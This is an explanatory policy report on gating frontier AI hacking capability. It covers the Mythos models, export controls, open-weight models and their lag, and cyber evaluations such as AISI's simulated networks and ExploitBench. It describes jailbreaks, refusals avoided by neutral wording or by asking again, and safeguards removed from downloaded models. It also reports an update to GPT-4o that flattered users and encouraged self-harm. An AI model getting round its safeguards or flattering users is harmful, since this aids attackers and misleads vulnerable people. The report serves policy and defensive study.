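# Developer gates or regulation: who should control the cyberattack capabilities of frontier AI

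## What is being restricted, and who can restrict it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the strongest of them became better than all but the best human specialists at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic and other Western developers responded with gates, which are limits that a developer sets on who may use a capability or for what. In June the United States government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind the leading models. The dispute is about whether developers or the state should control the ability to attack software. How much either can control depends on how a model reaches its users.

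The dispute became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It hoped to sell models of this class to everyone eventually, once it had better safeguards (technical measures that block, reduce or detect misuse).

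The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also saw the model carry out attacks in several stages. For that reason, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, considered but set aside the possibility that all this was a publicity stunt.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how Anthropic's model found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, a free operating system used on servers. The flaw was in code that lets machines share files over a network.

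The researchers put the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection. They ran the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a working procedure, and gave it a short paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw. Copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated. They read the code, guessed what might be wrong with it and ran the program to test the guess. After several hours and hundreds of files, one copy found the FreeBSD flaw. It was a zero-day, meaning the people who could fix it did not know it existed.

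This procedure does not depend on the searcher's intentions. A criminal trying to break into FreeBSD servers and a volunteer checking FreeBSD to protect its users would start with the same files and ask the same question about them.

The next step, writing an exploit, looks more like an attacker's work. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. The researchers asked the model for exploits to tell which findings were serious. In this case, they might have concluded from the source code alone that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not cover this code and that an outsider could take complete control of the server. FreeBSD's own notice is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs a login first. Anthropic had thousands of other suspected flaws to report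 at the time, more than the volunteers who maintain free software can deal with at once. A working exploit is the best evidence that they should handle a particular report first.

FreeBSD released its patch for the flaw on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the Mythos announcement. Its security notice credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and listed every supported version as affected (FreeBSD, 2026). Because FreeBSD is open source, anyone could download the patch and compare the old code with the new to see exactly where the flaw was, so the patch could also help attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls a vulnerability that is public and fixed, but still open on machines that lack the update, an N-day, and the time until the updates arrive the "patch gap".

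The gap became dangerous almost immediately for the FreeBSD flaw. *MAD Bugs* (2026), the security firm Calif's account of its own experiment, reports that the firm asked Claude for an exploit at 9:45 a.m. on 29 March, three days after the notice, and had one by 5 p.m. Defenders also have reason to try this. A team with thousands of servers needs to know whether an update can wait for the weekend, and a good way to find out is to try to break into one of its own machines.

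Attackers used to take longer to exploit a flaw after it was fixed. Xiao and colleagues recalled that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind it, and such delays gave administrators time to install updates. Even now, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Attackers have already taken advantage of the time patching takes. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw that a security team found with a one-hour AI scan and published in late April 2026. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. An attacker must still find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection, but creating the exploit used to be the part of an attack that most needed rare expertise.

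The FreeBSD case illustrates the path better than it illustrates any lead that Mythos Preview had. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critical blog post, points out that all eight downloadable models tested by the firm AISLE could detect the same flaw, and that Calif used Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale. Carlini and colleagues had already answered the second point by saying that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview did not. If both sides are right, then finding this sort of flaw was already easy, and Anthropic was mostly holding back the ability to exploit it without an expert's help.

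This work is dual use, meaning it is useful for both attack and defence. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, a model which cuts the time to find a flaw from months to hours helps both the developer who must fix it and the intruder who wants to use it. A developer cannot easily remove the offensive skills and keep the defensive ones. Carlini and colleagues report that the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, rather than from training specifically to hack. Those improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws. Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which has had some success with biological weapons. Whether this could work for hacking is an open question, according to *Open Technical Problems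 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), because the offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined.

A gate usually has to depend on something other than the skill itself, such as the user's identity, the stated purpose or the stage of the work. Its benefit depends on uplift, which is what a model lets a person do that other available tools don't. If a free download would serve an attacker equally well, a gate on the better-known model mainly inconveniences its honest customers.

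### Hosted models and published weights

Whether a gate is possible depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users can only send requests and read the answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, preferred "open-weight" because many releases leave out the training data and code that an outsider would need to rebuild the model. These omissions matter little for controlling misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

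A host can check who is opening an account and offer vetted access, which gives approved organisations or verified people fuller cyber capability than the public gets. It can run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the model and the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as risky. It can keep logs, search them for signs of an attack and close the account responsible. If all this fails, it can change the model or switch it off. Any of these controls can fail. Users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, but a host that notices one can act against it for every user at once.

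Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of these controls. Anyone who downloads the model can trivially disable filters that sit outside it, as Casper and colleagues pointed out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to reverse, but further training can undo it, and users have already made thousands of open-weight text models with safeguards disabled this way. The publisher also has no accounts to check and no logs to read.

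OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a serious fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version and hope that people switched.

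Two weaker controls remain after a model is published. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual misusers, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that determined ones can still find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubted that such terms have much effect, and cited allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

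The same features of open weights that worry security officials also attract many legitimate users. A bank may want to search its own code for flaws without sending that code to another company's servers, and an open-weight model makes this possible. Researchers can study the model directly, and developers with little money can adapt it.

Keeping weights private is not a guarantee either, because someone may steal them or competitors may catch up. The same survey reported no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. It puts the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, at less than a year on prominent general tests. After the April announcement, some observers feared that open-weight models could match Mythos Preview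 within six months, CMS reported.

### Four arrangements for deciding

In the simplest arrangement, the developer decides alone. The United States came close to this in April 2026. Federal policy favoured leaving AI companies free to innovate, and CMS's reading is that Anthropic was broadly free to decide whether to release Mythos Preview. The company chose caution and gave up some sales. A less patient competitor with the same model could have decided to release it more freely.

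The developer may instead make the decision under legal duties. Anthropic was technically already in this position, because California requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. But the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The code of practice that supports the European Union's AI Act is stricter, because a signatory may put a model of this class on the market only after concluding that the risk is acceptable. The developer still makes that judgement, but it must record its reasoning, and a regulator can ask to see it.

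Under a third arrangement, the state itself licenses or blocks access to a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models using an export control, a legal requirement to hold a licence before giving listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. An executive order from earlier that month falls between this arrangement and the previous one. In it, President Trump asked developers to show new models to the government 30 days before general release, which gives officials advance notice but no power to block the release.

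Finally, when the weights are public, nobody can restrict access. This arrangement always starts as one of the others, because a developer subject to some country's laws must first choose to publish the weights, and that choice cannot be reversed. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, treated this as the likely outcome. It cited Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a system from the Chinese firm 360 Digital Security Group, and concluded that an emerging class of capability would probably spread, so containing any single model would not be enough.

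Developers and regulators can therefore share control. A law can require a gate and leave its design to the company. A government order may also depend on the company's own controls, as the June directive did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, to comply. The order could have this effect only because Anthropic hosted the models. The same letter to the publisher of an open-weight model might have stopped further official downloads, but it would not have affected copies already on other people's machines.

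Rules also differ in what they govern. EU rules govern the model, which regulators identify mainly by the amount of computing used to train it. The June directive governed users according to their nationality, which AI companies had not generally needed to know. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, advised them to consider whether they now needed internal controls to determine nationality. Laws against breaking into computers govern the act, whatever tool the intruder used, but they help only if the police can find the intruder.

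A rule can also govern the target's defences instead of the AI model. In the spring of 2026, US officials were considering giving federal agencies three days to install security patches, down from about three weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. If an agency could meet that deadline, it would be protected equally well whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

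## How much more can the gated models do than open-weight ones?

Closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, according to the best estimates. In December 2026 a Chinese open-weight model did about as well in British government tests as Claude Mythos 5, which the United States had restricted in June. By then two newer OpenAI models had passed a test that both of those models failed. The lead seems to be larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws. It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the models themselves, because evaluators always test a model together with the software around it.

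### How evaluators test hacking skill

The most basic test is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 narrow tasks like this, covering skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute uses 70 of these tasks for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person who knows little about security, eight usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between.

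A model could do well on all of these and still fail at a real attack, which may take dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

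*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold for this test as a standard agent loop, in which the model reasons about what to do, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. The model has Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the record of its work grows too long, the scaffold condenses it.

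The network is easier to attack than a real company's should be. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that it has no defenders or defensive software, and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to the database exists. A model that a competent security team would catch in the first hour can still get a perfect score.

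*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how well models can exploit flaws that have already been found. It uses 41 public, fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets a short description of the flaw, the source code and the patch. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, to build the most powerful exploit it can. All the standard protections stay on. This is professional work, and Google offers $10,000 for each of these flaws to the first person who submits an exploit that runs their own code on the version of V8 then in use.

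Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead divided the work into 16 rungs:

- two for reaching the faulty code
- three for triggering the flaw, for example by crashing the program
- four for controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage
- five for reading and writing memory outside the sandbox, or learning where things are in it
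- two for hijacking the program and finally running the attacker's own code

Evaluators often report the share of rungs that a model reached, which can be misleading. Five of the 16 rungs only require the model to reach and trigger the flaw, so a model that did this for every flaw and then got stuck would score about 31% without producing a working exploit.

The grading is mechanical. For instance, to prove that it can read memory outside the sandbox, the model's code must return a random number that the grader has just put there. Other tests rely on a second AI model's judgement, which can be very inaccurate, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) showed in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They made 225 jailbreak attempts against Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-4o judged 40% of them successful. One of the researchers then read all the answers that GPT-4o had counted as successes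 and found nothing that an attacker could use. GPT-4o had often classified a well-organised refusal as compliance. Three other automated graders, using a published rubric, rated between 2% and 12% of the answers as harmful, so the true success rate may be slightly above zero, but it was far below 40%.

### What Mythos Preview could do

AISI tested Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it. The model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first to finish the 32-step network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

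These commonly quoted figures understate the abilities of the model that Anthropic's partners received. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one given to partners. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder reported that no model had completed both before.

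The two versions of Mythos Preview also help explain a confusing argument about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public. GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, and in April it became the second model to finish the 32-step network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic was holding back something people could already buy. Epoch AI replied that some comparisons had used the early version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which would hide any difference between them.

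The strongest models were further from a perfect score on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool as its scaffold. The other seven public models that Lee and Brumley tested did so on none. These results are probably the best public support for Anthropic's caution in April. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack.

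The difference looked smaller when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, ran its own version of ExploitBench. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the rungs and GPT-5.5 41%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Much of the change comes from counting rungs, most of which a model earns before it has a working exploit.

None of these numbers is an upper limit on what the models can do. AISI stopped each network attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview kept improving with larger token budgets up to that point. An attacker with more money could let it run longer.

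### Four to seven months

AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. It takes a new open-weight model, finds an older closed model that scores about the same, and counts the months between their releases.

It tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each of these Chinese models was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Each had five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

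The open-weight models did worse on the 32-step network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI combined the results and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

V4-Pro doesn't fit this range very well. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The estimate is therefore best read as the lag of the best open-weight model, and others may be further behind.

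AISI puts less weight on the network result than on the narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It is also hard to know why a model stops. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and a better scaffold could help with the latter. AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates them.

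A more serious limitation is that the estimate relies on a comparison with older models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. The July result showed that open-weight developers could keep up with the earlier, steadier progress but, as AISI pointed out, not whether they would repeat those jumps.

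A lag in months also doesn't measure how much less a model can do. AISI measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead could handle tasks about two to three times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend, so the difference was probably larger in the spring.

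The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the network using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared prices on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ.

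Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help an attacker whose model succeeds occasionally, since one success may be enough, but they don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

Epoch AI made a separate estimate using an index that combines scores from many hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range and longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI found on its index of general ability for the first part of 2026. Open-weight developers may find it harder to catch up in hacking than in other skills, although the two figures come from different months and different models.

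### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, before the weights were out. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the most capable closed American models, which they did not name. The table gives their main results. The closed models' average score on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

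| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of rungs reached | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| 32-step network, average steps completed | 17 | 28.5 |
| 32-step network, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which reached 24% of the rungs and got to step 11 on average. But Kimi K3's 32% is almost exactly what a model would score by triggering every flaw and going no further. It may well have got further on some flaws and less far on others, but it never reached the top rung. Someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in the summer would have had a good tool for showing that a known browser flaw was real, but would still have needed an expert to turn it into an attack.

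The network results put Kimi K3 closer to the leaders. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as the 16 for Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Its one complete attack came about three months after AISI reported the first ever, by Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. In April AISI had said nearly the same about Mythos Preview.

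In July, the lag was short for working through a badly defended network and longer for breaking into a well-protected browser engine, so no single number can describe it. The agencies' overall rating for Kimi K3 is also inconclusive, because it came from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) raises the same caveat but still takes the results to mean that the gap was real and narrowing.

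They also pointed out that UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, meaning the filters that a developer runs around a model. This makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but the public versions have the filters on. Kimi K3's own safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares Kimi K3 with models that only approved users, or someone who had found a good jailbreak, could use in this way. For everyone else, the closed models' lead would be smaller, and on some tasks Kimi K3 might be more useful.

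Open-weight developers train their models to refuse some requests, but whether a model refuses depends a great deal on the wording. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI then gave it, which involve building real exploits but describe the work in neutral terms. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again.

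### An open-weight match for Mythos 5

By the end of 2026, an open-weight model had reached the level that worried people in the spring, at least on networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do as well as Mythos 5 on the institute's new networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, about four months before Moonshot released the model and five before it published the weights. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download have become more dangerous.

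The new networks address some of the criticism of the old one. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. It runs live antivirus software on every machine and blocks weaker login methods, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. There are still no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that success wouldn't necessarily carry over to a well-defended network.

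*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused no requests, and AISI didn't need a jailbreak. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 again ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it.

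Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and two doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the better hacker. AISI's word, "comparably", is about as strong a claim as the results justify. A match on networks also doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write the browser exploits that Kimi K3 couldn't write in July.

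By then, closed models had advanced further. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, but Kovacs (2026) had reported the week before, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed it. Mythos 5 was also no longer Anthropic's most capable model. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027. If it is right, a restriction on any particular model will be effective for only a fairly short time, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

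### How much of the skill is in the model?

Hacking skill depends only partly on the model, though all these comparisons treat it as a property of the model. Finding flaws depends less on the model than exploiting them does.

In its June 2026 review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI assessed the two separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview's result a clear and large improvement, and ExploitBench was one of the tests that contributed most to it.

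The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Existing tests were too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws people had reported. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may explain the increase, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on an older model.

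A scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, allowed a fairer comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. This is probably partly because curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find.

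Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. Epoch AI attributed the low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill with exploits, which helps it check its own findings. For overloaded volunteer maintainers, a tool that wastes less of their time can be more useful than one that finds more flaws.

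AISLE made the sceptical case more directly by giving small downloadable models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The models recognised several besides the FreeBSD flaw, which is good evidence that a model doesn't need to be large to understand this kind of flaw.

Critics usually object that AISLE made the task much easier by choosing which code to show. Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files, whereas the small models saw a short passage picked because it contained a flaw. A test like this can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm over harmless code, and frequent false alarms would make a search through a whole operating system useless.

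The objection is fair, but it doesn't entirely defeat AISLE's argument. A scaffold can split a large program into short passages and show them to a cheap model one at a time, and other software can check the results. If this works well enough, an attacker could make up for a weaker model with better engineering.

Riegler and colleagues tried something similar on a very small scale. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it and gave it to a group of agents that all ran on the same open-weight model. The model had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The agents had a scaffold that searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program a hand-made collection of inputs and watched for crashes. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

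The researchers then removed the hand-made parts and ran the same model on the same program. Its score fell from nine out of nine to zero because it produced no input that triggered any of the flaws. It did point to two of the faulty lines, but it named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

Conventional security software in the scaffold, rather than the tiny model, found nearly all the flaws. The pattern search and the hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine. The model was credited with one, which another part of the scaffold had also found. The researchers had improved the software through five versions against these same nine flaws, and they accept that the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other programs. They argue that anyone who saw only the final score would have credited the model with skills it didn't have.

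Stronger evidence that scaffolds matter comes from AgentFlow, another group's system that Riegler and colleagues describe. AgentFlow searches automatically for better scaffolds. Using a mid-sized open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 processors for a week, which is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a government or a successful criminal group. The same researchers also found that one model's success rate on a set of 89 general computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

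ExploitBench suggests the opposite. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same plain scaffold, so the difference between 18 working exploits for Mythos Preview and none for the public models must come from the models. Coaching the models during the task and letting them use their developers' own tools saved time and money, but the public models still produced only one working exploit, by GPT-5.5.

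Together, the results suggest that a good scaffold and enough computing power can make up for a weaker model in searching a lot of code. Scaffolds and computing power help much less with building a difficult exploit, which is also where the gated models have been furthest ahead.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk increasingly lies in the whole system, including the tools and freedom that people give the model. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells security services to the US government, so it has an interest in defining the threat broadly. But Riegler and colleagues agree, and they argue that if hacking ability belongs to the whole system, the legal duty to assess it should fall on whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, this was the person who built the scaffold.

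They find support for this in existing law. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a manufacturer that uses someone else's component must check it and is responsible for the security of the finished product. The EU's AI Act applies less clearly to scaffold builders. It covers those who provide, deploy, distribute or import AI systems, and someone who builds a scaffold for internal testing may do none of these. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a scaffold uses none.

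The proposal would apply only to evaluators, companies and public buyers who publish or rely on hacking scores. They would have to say how much of a score came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Criminals would ignore the duty, as Riegler and colleagues admit, and anyone with the skill can write a scaffold and share it. The proposal would give governments better information about what they are restricting, without restricting anything itself.

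Their results also support gates more than the paper's title suggests. Without the hand-made scaffold, the small model was useless for attacking even a toy program, and most would-be attackers can't build one. For them, access to a strong model makes a large difference. Riegler and colleagues reply that governments worry mainly about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who do have the skill, and that a scaffold becomes available to everyone once somebody publishes it. This answer is reasonable for the most capable attackers but weaker for the much larger number who depend on whatever tools they can find.

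Riegler and colleagues also concede that a developer's own tests can only show the least a model can do, because someone else may build a better scaffold later. They call this the best argument for restricting access, since a developer that can't know its model's limits has good reason to be careful about who uses it. They want developers to test open-weight models with strong scaffolds before release, because developers can't monitor these models afterward.

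## How do developers gate offensive capability, and how well do the gates hold?

The models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to the public refuse or block most offensive hacking, while selected customers get versions that allow more of it. Anthropic's two versions are the same model with different safeguards. At the end of June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of attempts, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that unlocked its public version for hacking in general. But testers got past the safeguards on particular tasks, and AISI needed only a few hours to get its first answers to offensive questions. The gates probably stop most casual misuse and slow experts down. They depend heavily on each company's judgement about what to block and whom to trust.

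### When a model needs a gate

A developer's safety framework is its published policy for handling severe risks. It normally contains thresholds, which describe abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry body's comparison of its members' policies, found that most hacking thresholds describe some version of two abilities: helping someone with little training carry out a sophisticated attack, and carrying out a whole attack without human help.

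The companies define their thresholds very differently. Amazon's is a model that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate exploits for them. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. The first is a fully automated break-in at a large company that has installed its patches and requires multifactor authentication. The second is finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that helps attackers enough in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

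An outsider could try to test Meta's thresholds. AISI's simulated networks come fairly close to the first one, although they lack human defenders. Google's threshold is much harder to test because it depends on a forecast of how much harm attackers would do. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant". It also found that the frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

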